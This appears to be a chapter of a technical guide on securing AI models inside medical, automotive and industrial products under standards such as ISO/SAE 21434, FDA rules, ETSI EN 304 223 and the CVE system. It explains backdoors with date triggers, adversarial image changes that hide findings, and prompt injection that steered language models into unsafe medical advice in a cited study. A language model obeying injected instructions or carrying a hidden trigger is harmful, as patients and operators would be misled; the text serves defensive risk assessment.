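The device can send the hosted language model only 120 possible inputs, so an outsider can't insert a trigger phrase. But something the supplier's system adds automatically, such as the date, could act as the trigger, as in *SilentCall*. Tests in October would then not show how the model behaves in January. The software that compares the side in the draft with the original finding would still detect a wrong side, whatever the cause, and the integrator could extend it to compare size, position and certainty too.

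## Applying cybersecurity standards to a model

A backdoor is already in the model when the device reaches a hospital. Once the device is in use, attackers can also target it through the hospital network, its updates or the films it reads. The integrator cannot defend equally against all these attacks, and security standards help it decide which matter most. One of the most detailed procedures for this is the car industry's threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), from ISO/SAE 21434. TARA works well for ordinary software, but some of its assumptions do not hold for a trained model.

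### The steps of a TARA

A car's brake controller might obey messages on an internal network that it shares with the entertainment unit, which has a mobile internet connection.

| Step | What the engineers do | Brake example |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | List what needs protection, and whether secrecy, integrity or availability matters | Integrity of the brake command |
| Damage scenarios | Describe the harm if the asset loses that property | The car brakes hard on a motorway and a lorry hits it |
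| Impact rating | Rate the harm from negligible to severe | Severe |
| Threat scenarios | State what would cause the damage | Someone sends a false brake command |
| Attack paths | Set out the attacker's actions in order | Break into the entertainment unit, then send messages on the internal network |
| Attack feasibility | Rate the effort the path requires | Low |
| Risk value | Combine impact and feasibility, from 1 to 5 | 3 |
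| Treatment | Avoid, reduce, share or retain the risk | Reduce it with a gateway that blocks brake commands from the entertainment unit |

Engineers rate safety, financial, operational and privacy impacts separately. Synopsys, a software security vendor, notes that they rate the impact on road users, not on the company. The cost of a recall therefore does not count.

Feasibility replaces the probability that a safety engineer would use. Random hardware failures have a measurable frequency, but a determined attacker acts as soon as the attack is affordable, as itemis, which sells TARA software, explains. The standard therefore rates the effort an attack takes, and less effort means higher feasibility. Under its most detailed method, engineers give points for five factors. Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting (2025), in *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility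 Determination*, reproduce the scale:

| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to 1 week 0; 1 month 1; 6 months 4; 3 years 10; longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the item | Public 0; restricted 3; confidential 7; strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several bespoke tools 9 |

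A total of 0 to 13 points means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The brake attack might take an expert (6) six months (4) with confidential design documents (7) and specialised equipment (4). The mobile connection is always on, so the window of opportunity adds 0 points, and the total of 21 means the attack has low feasibility.

A company may choose how to combine impact and feasibility into a risk value. For a severe impact, an example matrix in the standard gives a value of 2 if feasibility is very low, 3 if low, 4 if medium and 5 if high. If the company decides to reduce the risk, it writes a cybersecurity goal for the design to meet. If it shares or retains the risk, it records a cybersecurity claim, as Kayashima, Kawaguchi and colleagues describe.

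The points are less exact than they look. Röttgermann and colleagues compared the scale with HEAVENS, an older Swedish scheme that leaves out elapsed time, across all 256 combinations of the other four factors. After some adjustment, the two gave the same feasibility level in 189 cases and differed by one level in the other 67. They add that different experts will score the same attack differently, and no scoring system can correct this. ISO/SAE 21434 also permits a much simpler method that considers only how remotely the attacker can act, and the researchers expect its results to differ even more.

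### What US law requires of medical devices

Medical device makers do not have to use a TARA, but section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act imposes binding security duties on them in the United States. According to FDA, Congress enacted the section on 29 December 2022, and it covers the main types of application to market a device. It applies to any "cyber device", meaning one that contains software, can connect to the internet and has features that an attacker could exploit. The X-ray device qualifies because it calls a hosted model.

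The manufacturer must submit a plan for finding and fixing security flaws after release. It must also supply updates and patches, and have processes that give reasonable assurance that the device is secure. Finally, it must provide an SBOM that covers commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software components. Blue Goat Cyber, a consultancy, warns that FDA can put an application on hold during its first technical screening if this information is missing.

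These duties apply easily to the inference library but less clearly to the image model, because the section refers to software components and does not mention weights. The integrator should list the model anyway, since FDA's draft guidance on AI-enabled devices calls for an account of pre-trained models. The duty to supply patches is harder to meet for the model than for the library. Volunteers can often repair a library by changing a few lines, but the integrator can usually repair a model only by retraining it, and cannot be certain that retraining has removed the weakness.

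FDA explains what it expects in *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), which replaced a June 2025 version. The new version changes little of substance. It replaces references to the old quality rules with references to the new ones and to ISO 13485 (Al-Faruque, *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance to align with QMSR*, 2026), and FDA issued it under the procedure for minor changes (DLA Piper, *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance*, 2026). The recommendations are not binding (Bloomberg Government, *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies*, 2026), but FDA's reviewers use them.

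Like the car standard, the guidance advises manufacturers to rate how easily someone could exploit a flaw, not how probable an attack is. It also recommends a threat model that marks the trust boundaries, the points where data passes from a less trusted part of the system to a more trusted one. The X-ray device has at least two, one where films arrive from the hospital network and one where draft reports return from the language model's supplier. Security engineers normally protect a boundary by checking who sent the data and whether it has the right format. An altered film from the hospital's own archive could pass both checks.

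### IEC 81001-5-1

IEC 81001-5-1 is the international standard for secure development of health software. It fits the practices of IEC 62443-4-1, the industrial standard, into the life cycle of IEC 62304, the medical software standard, so a manufacturer that already follows IEC 62304 can add security work at each stage. The FDA recognises IEC 81001-5-1, and Evertiq's *No AI without security* (2026), an article by a supplier of medical electronics, lists both it and the EU's medical device regulation as sources of specific security requirements.

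The standard sorts software items by who carries the security risk. For "maintained" software, the manufacturer takes on the risk. For "supported" software, it commits to telling customers about known risks. For "required" software, it considers only the risks it knew about before release. The integrator can reasonably treat the inference library as maintained, because it can repair the code if the volunteers stop. The fine-tuned image model also has to be maintained, since nobody else will look after it, although the integrator has fewer ways to repair it. The hosted language model can at best be supported, because the integrator can warn hospitals about a weakness in it and can stop using it, but cannot change it.

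### Zones and conduits in plants

Plant operators run equipment from dozens of suppliers for decades, and much of it will never receive another patch. IEC 62443 therefore has them divide the plant into zones (groups of equipment with the same security needs) and identify the conduits (communication channels) between zones. Each zone and conduit gets a target security level from 1 (protection against accidental or casual misuse) to 4 (protection against skilled attackers with extensive resources). The operator then decides which traffic each conduit may carry and blocks the rest.

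In the chemical reactor described earlier, the separate shutdown system would have its own zone with a high target level. The model could sit in a less protected zone, and its conduit to the control program would carry one number, the recommended temperature. An attacker who took over the model could then send a bad recommendation but could not reach the shutdown system.

Nine national security agencies from seven countries, including CISA, recommend a similar layout in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Operational technology is the computers that control physical equipment. The guidance uses the Purdue model, which arranges a plant's systems in levels, from sensors at level 0 to the business network at levels 4 and 5. Predictive models typically run at levels 0 to 3, and language models at levels 4 and 5, often on data exported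 from the plant. The agencies advise operators to push data out to the model rather than give it standing access to the control network.

Zones and conduits control which equipment can communicate and what kind of message it can send, but not how a permitted message affects a model. For example, if a language model reads maintenance logs, a contractor's entry reaches it through an approved conduit in the approved format, whatever the entry contains.

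### Attacks through a model's inputs

The standards described so far assume that an attacker has to break something, such as a password check or a badly written program, but many attacks on models use only ordinary inputs. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks by the kind of model, the stage of the attack, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. Apart from poisoning and other tampering before delivery, three groups of attacks matter most for a finished product.

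In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input so that the model gives a wrong answer. The change can be too small for a person to notice, or it can look harmless, like a sticker on a stop sign.

In an indirect prompt injection attack, the attacker hides instructions in a document, web page or record that a language model will read, and the model follows them as if its user had written them. This is possible because the model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text. A conventional database program can keep commands and data apart, but nobody has found a reliable way to make a language model do so.

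Privacy attacks extract information about the training data. In membership inference, the attacker works out whether a particular person's record was in the training set. In model inversion, the attacker reconstructs sensitive details from the model's outputs. Language models also sometimes repeat passages of their training text word for word. In an industrial example from the CISA guidance, pressure and temperature readings that a plant would normally soon discard can remain in a model's weights in statistical form, where they might reveal how the plant operates.

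A TARA's privacy category covers the people who use the product, but the patients whose films the integrator used for fine-tuning may live in another country and never encounter the device. An integrator that adopts the automotive method should add these patients to the list of people who could be harmed.

### Why a low error rate gives no protection

The integrator found that its image model misses 6.4% of collapsed lungs. That figure describes films as hospitals produce them, while an attacker cares about a different quantity:

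ordinary miss rate = share of positive films x that the model misses

miss rate under attack = share of positive films x for which the model misses x + δ, for at least one permitted change δ

The second rate can be close to 100% even if the first is close to zero, because the attacker can choose the change and needs only one that works.

A simple model makes clear why such changes exist. Suppose a model multiplies the brightness of each of n pixels by a weight and adds up the results:

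score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

A high score means a collapsed lung. For simplicity, suppose all the weights have the same size, |w|, with some positive and some negative. If a tester randomly brightens or darkens each pixel by a small amount ε, most of the changes cancel out, and the score typically changes by only ε|w|√n. An attacker who knows the signs of the weights can darken the pixels with positive weights and brighten the others, so that every change lowers the score, by a total of ε|w|n.

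The attacker's change to the score is therefore √n times as large as the tester's, although both altered every pixel by the same amount. A 224-by-224-pixel image, a common size for models trained on photographs, has n = 50,176, so √n is 224. Random noise that moved the score by 0.01 would look harmless in a test, but an equally faint pattern chosen by the attacker would move it by 2.24. Deep networks are more complicated, but for small changes to a single image they often behave enough like this for the attack to work.

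Adding random noise to test films, as the Dundalk checklist suggests, is still useful because X-ray machines produce noise, but the result cannot support a security claim. To support one, the integrator needs testers who search for the worst change to a film. Even if they find no harmful change, one may exist that their method missed.

### Attacks on real cars and on medical advice

Researchers have usually demonstrated evasion on a model by itself, and a complete product can behave differently. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested published attacks against the sign recognition systems of cars already on sale. Overall, the attacks succeeded much less often than the earlier research suggested, although one worked every time against one function of one system.

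The researchers attribute much of the difference to a design they call spatial memorisation. Once the car has recognised a sign, it keeps the sign in memory for that stretch of road, even if the camera loses it in later frames. To hide a stop sign, an attacker must therefore make the model miss it from the first frame in which it is readable. The design also makes a fake sign easier to plant, because the model has to detect it only briefly. An integrator cannot predict either effect by attacking the model alone, so it needs to test the whole product.

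A medical test of prompt injection had worse results. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) ran 216 simulated conversations between patients and three commercial language models. In half of them, they inserted text designed to steer the model towards an unsafe treatment. The models recommended that treatment in 102 of the 108 manipulated conversations (94%), including 33 of the 36 with the most dangerous advice, such as thalidomide during pregnancy. Suppliers have since replaced these small, cheap models, so the rate may not hold for current ones. The study also assumes that the attacker can insert text into the conversation, which a product's design can sometimes prevent.

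The X-ray device prevents it because it can send the language model only 120 fixed inputs. If the integrator later sent the doctor's referral letter as well, so that the draft could mention the patient's history, anyone able to write in that letter could try to instruct the model.

### Rating an attack on the X-ray device

The image model has no such protection, because it has to accept whatever film arrives. Suppose an attacker wants the device to miss collapsed lungs at one hospital. The asset is the integrity of the model's finding. In the damage scenario, a patient dies while their film waits in the queue. The device's maximum waiting time makes that less likely, but a patient can die before the limit, so the impact is severe. In the attack path, the attacker breaks into the hospital network, intercepts films on their way from the X-ray machine, and makes faint changes that hide the collapsed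 lung from the model, though a radiologist could still see it.

The table shows this attack's ratings on the automotive TARA scale under three assumptions about the attacker. Nobody has calibrated the scale's points for hospitals, so the ratings are more useful for comparison than as absolute values.

| Factor | Attacker must steal the device's own weights | Attacker works from the public model | Someone has published a working tool |
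|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 6 months: 4 | 6 months: 4 | 1 week: 0 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the item | Confidential: 7 | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Moderate: 4 | Moderate: 4 | Moderate: 4 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 21 | 14 | 7 |
| Feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
| Risk value | 3 | 4 | 5 |

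All three columns describe the same device. The second is a more realistic starting point than the first, which an engineer who thinks of the fine-tuned weights as a trade secret would fill in. An attacker without those weights could download the university group's file, fine-tune it on public chest X-rays and develop the attack on that copy. Changes that fool one model often fool another trained for a similar task, an effect known as transfer, and this is more likely if both models started from the same weights. The rating could move to the third column as soon as someone posts a program for the attack online.

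### A weakness without a patch

Ordinary flaws can also become easier to exploit overnight, when someone publishes an attack. The difference is that the supplier then releases a patch, the integrator installs it, and the attack path closes. A TARA depends on this sequence. As *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) explains, elapsed time includes the time needed to identify the vulnerability, so a product scores better if its flaws are hard to find. But an attacker can assume from the start that small, well-chosen changes to an image will fool an image model, so the only work left is finding those changes, and a computer does most of it.

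Retraining does not prevent these attacks either. The new model will resist some of the old changes, but it will have weaknesses of its own, which an attacker can search for in the same way. Vassilev and colleagues describe three better defences. Adversarial training adds altered examples to the training set, labelled with the right answers. Randomised smoothing adds noise to many copies of an input and takes the most common answer. Formal verification proves mathematically that no change below a certain size can alter the answer, but such proofs are hard to obtain for large networks. Each defence reduces accuracy or adds computing time, and each covers only the kinds of change its designers considered.

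A TARA is still useful for models because the attacker has to deliver the altered input, and the method is good at analysing delivery. The integrator can require X-ray machines to sign each film, so that the device rejects any film altered in transit. The attacker would then have to take over the X-ray machine. That might need an expert (6), a month (1), restricted knowledge of the machine (3) and a difficult window of opportunity (10), for a total of 20. Feasibility falls to low and the risk value to 3, even if a tool for fooling the model is freely available. Signing also stops an attacker with no knowledge of AI from replacing a sick patient's film with a healthy person's.

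This treatment cannot be applied to every product. A car's vision system has to process street signs that anyone can alter with a sticker, and a language model that answers email has to process messages from strangers. The integrator of such a product must assume that attacks will sometimes succeed and must limit the harm a wrong output can cause, just as it does for the model's accidental errors.

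### Newer texts on AI security

In December 2025, standards bodies and government agencies published three texts that address these attacks directly.

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European telecommunications standards body, is the most useful standard for an integrator. It sets out 13 principles for the whole life of an AI system and assigns them to developers, system operators and data custodians. Threat models should cover poisoning, model inversion and membership inference. An organisation that uses a poorly documented model must justify the choice in writing and add safeguards. If a model can do more than the product needs, such as reading images when the product only sends text, the developer must manage the extra risk.

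The standard also allows for weaknesses that have no fix. Developers must provide patches "where possible" and have contingency plans for when they cannot. If a developer cannot resolve a threat, it must tell the operator, who must tell the users. But another provision requires developers and operators to ensure that AI systems can withstand adversarial attacks. No image model today meets a strict reading of that requirement, and the standard states that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls. A sensible assessor would accept a system that limits the harm from a successful attack.

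NIST's draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) adds AI considerations to the institute's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary list of outcomes that many organisations use to manage security. It covers three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. Only the first concerns the model inside a product. The draft can help a manufacturer organise its security department, but it is not written for judging a particular device. In November 2026, NIST was still reviewing comments and had renamed the work the *Cyber SI Profile* (for "super intelligence") on its project page.

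The joint guidance on operational technology is the most direct about what AI should not do. It warns that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in plants, and advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved. If the AI fails, the process should revert to conventional automation or manual control. The guidance also suggests contract terms that other security texts lack. Vendors should tell operators if they find signs that the AI can give improper advice or act inappropriately, even without a security flaw, and operators should be able to switch AI features off. If vendors agreed to the notification term, it would partly make up for the lack of anomaly lists for pre-trained models.

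| Text | What it adds | Does it bind anyone? | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Duties for developers, operators and data custodians; disclosure of threats that nobody can fix | Only through a contract or a claim to follow it | Adopted on 8 December 2025; national bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish it |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile | AI considerations for an organisation's whole security programme | No | Preliminary draft; comments closed on 30 January 2026 |
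| Joint guidance on operational technology | Limits on AI in plant control; contract terms for vendors | No | Published on 3 December 2025 |

*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EVS, 2025), the Estonian standards body's entry for the ETSI standard, lists no related EU directive or regulation, so following the standard does not give a manufacturer a presumption of compliance with EU law. The binding European rule on attacks on AI models is Article 15 of the EU AI Act. It requires makers of high-risk systems to take appropriate measures against poisoned data, tampered pre-trained components and inputs designed to cause mistakes, and it applies to medical devices from August 2028.

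If the integrator of the X-ray device voluntarily adopts the ETSI standard, it counts as a developer, because the definition includes firms that adapt an existing model. The university group may fall outside the standard, since ETSI did not design it for academics who build AI only for research. The integrator would then have to disclose unresolved threats. Its security instructions should warn hospitals that someone could alter a film so that the device misses a collapsed lung that a radiologist would see, and that no update will fully remove this weakness. The instructions should also tell hospitals to connect the device only to X-ray machines that sign their films.

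## Tracking flaws and supplier changes after release

Over the years that hospitals use the X-ray device, people will find flaws in its components, and suppliers will change components or withdraw them. Security teams have an established routine for handling new flaws in ordinary software. This routine works well for the device's inference library, partly for the image model, and hardly at all for the hosted language model.

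### The ordinary cycle

Suppose a researcher finds that a malformed image crashes quickinfer, the inference library. She tells the volunteers privately, and they prepare a corrected version, 2.4.3. The flaw then gets a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue so everyone can refer to it the same way. The catalogue holds well over 200,000 flaws and grows by more than 30,000 a year, according to Radanliev and colleagues.

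Someone also rates the flaw's severity from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In version 3.1, which many databases still use, the basic score for a flaw that affects only the faulty component is the sum of two parts:

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and each is 0, 0.22 or 0.56. The other four factors describe how the attacker reaches the flaw, how complex the attack is, and whether it needs a login or a user's help. The quickinfer flaw causes only a full loss of availability (0.56), so its impact is 3.60. An attacker can trigger it over a network with little effort, no login and no help, which gives 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89. The total, rounded up, is 7.5. A photo app with the same library would also get 7.5, because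 the basic score does not depend on what the product is for.

A scanning tool then matches the flaw to the SBOM. The integrator works out whether the flaw affects its product and publishes the answer as a VEX statement with one of four values: not affected, affected, fixed or under investigation. If the X-ray device passes films through the faulty image reader, the answer is "affected". The integrator installs version 2.4.3, reruns its tests, releases the update with a new SBOM and changes the statement to "fixed".

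This routine is under strain. Notes from a July forum of the CVE Program (2026) report that AI tools have sharply increased the number of flaws people find. Some participants described ten times as many reports, many of them duplicates or false alarms. Inconsistent names and missing identifiers also make it hard to connect a flaw in a library to the products that contain it. One speaker, from the bank Capital One, said that engineers can spend longer debating whether a flaw is exploitable than they would need to fix it. Skipping that debate makes sense for a website, but a medical device maker has to retest the whole device after each fix, so a careful finding of "not affected" can save it weeks of work.

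### Reporting under the Cyber Resilience Act

Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to notify the authorities when an attacker is actively exploiting a vulnerability in their product or when a severe incident affects the product's security.

| Deadline | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours after learning of it | Early warning | Early warning |
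| 72 hours after learning of it | Details of the flaw, the attack and any countermeasures | First assessment of the incident |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix or other countermeasure is available | One month after the 72-hour report |

Manufacturers submit the reports through a single platform to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. They must also inform affected users. The duty covers products already on the market, although most of the Act applies only from December 2027. The Act also requires manufacturers to keep a product's SBOM up to date (Zhang, Lyu and Habibi Gharakheili, 2026, *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials*).

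These rules apply to the maker of the chemical reactor's control system but not to the X-ray integrator, because the Act exempts medical devices. EU medical device law requires the integrator to report serious incidents within 15 days, or 10 if a patient dies. That duty depends on harm to a patient, so it can apply even when the image model fails without an attack.

The Cyber Resilience Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that a cyber threat can exploit, whether or not it has a CVE number. A manufacturer may therefore have to report an attack on its product's model even if the weakness is not in any catalogue. The 24-hour reporting period starts only when the manufacturer learns of the attack, and someone who fools a model with a slightly altered image may leave no trace.

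### When a model weakness qualifies for a CVE

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. Behaviour without a security impact should not count. Ways around inherently imperfect detection methods generally should not count either, including many tricks for getting past a language model's content filter. A product modified to be malicious, for example with a backdoor, "may" count.

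NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that a model that answers a manipulated input wrongly is still working as designed, and that the fault lies with the application that let the input through. The article compares this with attacks in which someone types database commands into a web form, where the database runs the commands as designed and the form needs the fix. It adds that almost every model is open to the same kinds of attack, so a CVE for one model would give users nothing to act on. It makes an exception for a deliberately poisoned weights file, because users can identify and replace it.

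The comparison works for some attacks. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists a prompt-injection flaw in GitLab, a platform for software developers, with exact version ranges. The flaw was in the product, so a scanner can look for it in the usual way. The comparison fails for the image model, because the web form can be programmed to reject commands, but nobody knows how to program the X-ray device to reject every harmful film. NVIDIA also publishes models and would receive some of the CVEs it argues against.

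The CVE Board discussed a draft playbook in which its AI working group attributes most issues to applications rather than to the models themselves. According to Zafran's *No CVE No Problem*, the group would generally exclude prompt injection from CVE coverage if it only evades a filter, but could include cases that expose personal data.

For the X-ray device, the rules would probably work out as follows.

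| Weakness | CVE? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A malformed film crashes the inference library | Yes | Loss of availability in a named version |
| Loading a weights file runs hidden code | Usually, for the loading software | The flaw is in the loader or file format |
| The university group's weights contain a backdoor | Possibly | The rules say such products "may" count |
| A faint change to a film hides a collapsed lung | Disputed | It harms integrity, but nearly all image models share it |
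| The model misses more collapsed lungs on portable films | No | No attacker and no security impact |
| The hosted model writes "right" for "left" by mistake | No | An error, not a breach of security |

The last two rows list the two weaknesses most likely to hurt a patient, and a security team that monitors only the CVE catalogue will miss both.

### Who would publish it

The CVE Program authorises organisations to assign CVE numbers to flaws, usually in their own products. OpenAI is one of them. Its policy (OpenAI, 2025) excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other problems with a model's behaviour, which it asks people to report through separate channels. OpenAI also generally doesn't assign CVE numbers to flaws on its own servers. This makes sense for most customers, since they have nothing to install. The X-ray integrator would still want to know when the problem started and ended,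 because radiologists may have signed faulty reports in that time.

The university group has no such authority. A researcher who found a backdoor in its file could turn to a CVE assigner of last resort, such as CISA. A CISA speaker at the July forum said that abandoned projects are hard to route and that these assigners rely on suppliers to confirm the technical details. The university group does not answer messages, so nobody would confirm the details for its file.

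### From a base model to its descendants

Once the backdoor is public, a search of SBOMs will find the integrator's fine-tuned model only if the model's entry records the file it was fine-tuned from. If a hospital bought a different device from a firm that had bought its model from a specialist, the hospital would depend on each company in the chain to pass on the warning.

The integrator then has to decide what to put in its VEX statement. VEX has five standard reasons for a "not affected" status, all written for code.

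| Reason | For the inference library | For a model |
|---|---|---|
| The component is absent | Check the SBOM | Check the model's ancestry as well as its hash |
| The faulty code is absent | Compare versions | Nobody can point to the faulty weights |
| The product never runs the faulty code | Trace which functions it calls | Nearly every input uses nearly all the weights |
| Attackers cannot control the input | Follow the data | True of the language model's 120 fixed inputs, but not of films |
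| The product already blocks the attack | Test the protection | The side check blocks drafts that name the wrong side; nothing similar exists for missed collapsed lungs |

The integrator cannot give any of these reasons for the image model with confidence. If the researcher publishes the trigger, the integrator can add it to films that show a collapsed lung and test whether the model still detects the collapse. A good result is useful evidence, but a slightly different trigger might still work. If the trigger is secret, the integrator can honestly state only "affected", or "under investigation" while it replaces the model.

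### What a patch does to a model

Retraining the image model to repair a fault can also change its answers on films that have nothing to do with that fault.

Suppose the integrator fine-tunes the model on more films from portable machines, where it had missed 9 of 60 collapsed lungs. The integrator then runs the old and new versions on the same 500 films.

| Films | Missed by old version | Newly found | Newly missed | Missed by new version |
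|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portable machines (60) | 9 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| All others (440) | 23 | 10 | 11 | 24 |
| Total (500) | 32 | 16 | 12 | 28 |

The new version misses 28 collapsed lungs, down from 32. It finds 16 that the old version missed, but misses 12 that the old version found. If the two versions were equally good overall, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance more than half the time, so the test does not show that the new version is better. A radiologist should look at the 12 films before release, because the old version may be safer if they all show large collapses that could kill within the hour.

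Comparing two versions on a fixed set of films is the most useful regression test for a model, because it shows which cases have different results. The integrator should add unseen films for each release, so that it does not keep choosing versions by their results on the same set.

### Flaw reports and scores for AI

Several researchers want a separate reporting system for faults that the CVE catalogue leaves out. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) observes that, unlike ordinary bug reports, reports about models need statistical evidence and often concern bias or trustworthiness more than security. For example, 9 missed collapsed lungs in 60 portable X-rays is a finding that someone else can check, whereas a single miss proves little. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard report form, legal protection for outside researchers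 who test in good faith, and a way to send each report to every developer whose models may share the flaw.

The last idea would help integrators most, since a base model's flaws spread to firms its publisher doesn't know about. But neither proposal requires a publisher to act on a report, and an integrator would still need someone to test whether the flaw remains in its own model.

It is also unclear how to score such flaws. CVSS has no metric for failure rate, so an attack that works on 30% of films and one that works on every film could both count as a full loss of integrity. Either would score 7.5 ("high") if the assessor calls the attack simple, or 5.9 ("medium") if the assessor calls it complex. OWASP is drafting an AI scoring system, AIVSS, but it adds points for the autonomy and tools of AI agents, which are irrelevant to an image model that only sorts films.

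People score flaws inconsistently even with the existing system, CVSS. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 196 CVSS users. In a follow-up with 59 participants, 68% gave the same flaws different severity ratings than they had before. A speaker at the CVE forum warned that language models tend to exaggerate severity when asked directly for a score, and do better when they judge each factor separately. Nobody appears to have tested how consistently people score flaws in AI models, so an integrator should treat any such score as one assessor's opinion.

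Researchers have also begun to count how often AI weaknesses appear in the CVE catalogue. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) sorts CVEs from 2021 to 2025 into those unrelated to AI, those in the AI supply chain and those that involve attacks on models. Such counts include only registered weaknesses, so they miss any that the catalogue's rules exclude, however common.

### Pinned files and hosted models

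The integrator can pin the image model, which means keeping the device on one exact model file. With a hosted model, only the supplier controls which version runs.

| | Pinned weights file | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides when it changes | The integrator | The supplier |
| Return to an earlier version | At any time | Only while the supplier still runs it |
| Repair of a flaw | The integrator has to do it | The supplier can do it, perhaps without notice |
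| End of support | The file keeps working | The function stops |

A pinned model can still perform worse when the conditions it is used in change. IMDRF calls this drift, and lists new patient groups and new clinical habits among its causes. A new make of X-ray machine can have the same effect. The integrator can watch for drift by comparing the model's finding on each film with the radiologist's signed report, and counting the disagreements separately for each hospital and machine.

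Many suppliers of hosted models offer dated versions that stay fixed for a while, and an integrator should use one whenever it can.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. The model's accuracy in judging whether numbers were prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

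Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, replied that the test measured a change in behavior more than a loss of ability. Every number in the test was prime. When they tried non-prime numbers, they found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so neither was checking whether the number was prime. The programs failed mainly because the June version put formatting marks around the code. Chen and colleagues later used equal numbers of primes and non-primes and found that accuracy still fell from 84% to 51%, which they attributed partly to the newer version no longer following an instruction to reason step by step.

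The criticism matters to anyone who wants to know whether the model got worse. But for an integrator, a change in the model's behavior can do as much harm as a loss of capability. Software that expects plain text will fail if the model starts adding formatting marks, even if the text itself is good.

### When the supplier withdraws a model

Customers can also lose access to a hosted model. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was suspended. On 28 August that year, after SpaceX bought Cursor, a maker of programming tools, OpenAI announced that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models and proposed 12 November as the shut-off date. No test of the models or of Cursor's product could have predicted this, because the reason was a change of owner.

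The notice came 76 days ahead. A software company can replace a model in that time, but a medical device maker might not be able to. The maker would first have to choose and test a new model. FDA's target for then deciding on a 510(k), a common type of application, is 90 days, not counting time the agency spends waiting for answers. An integrator should therefore either keep a second, already tested model in reserve or make sure that the device is safe without the function.

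### Approving changes in advance

Regulators of ordinary devices expect changes to be rare and want to review the important ones, but AI models change more often. In 2021, RAPS's *Software as a Medical Device* described manufacturers setting boundaries for a model's performance, such as a minimum detection rate, and a protocol for changing the model. It also said users should know whether they could reject a change or return to the previous version.

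US law now provides for a similar arrangement, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits it with the original application, and under FDA's guidance it has three parts. The first describes the planned changes. The second sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, and test and release each change, with the limits the result must meet. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how the changes affect each other. If FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The EU AI Act has a comparable rule for changes that the provider specified at the first assessment.

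Such a plan suits the image model, because the integrator decides when to retrain it and on what. It suits the hosted model less well, because the integrator would have to describe a change that another company will design later and may not explain. The integrator could define the change by its results, for example "a newer version from the same supplier that passes these tests", but it is uncertain whether FDA would find that specific enough. IMDRF identifies changes in outside general-purpose models as a risk to a device's performance but discusses change plans only in outline.

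UN Regulation 156 requires car makers to have a certified process for managing software updates and to check before each update whether it affects anything the authorities approved. Identification numbers connect the approved functions to the software versions in each car. If an over-the-air update fails, the car must return to the previous version or enter a safe state. The regulation defines software as data and instructions, so it covers a weights file in the car more clearly than the Cyber Resilience Act does, which refers to computer code. If the car instead reaches the model over a network, the supplier can replace the model without updating the car, and the identification number stays the same.

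### An update of the hosted language model

Suppose the supplier of the X-ray device's language model announces on 1 March that it will retire the current version on 31 May and offers a successor. The integrator already has a change plan that covers newer versions from this supplier and changes to the instructions the device gives the model. Under the plan, none of 3,000 drafts may name the wrong side or add a finding, and at least 99% must pass the device's own checks.

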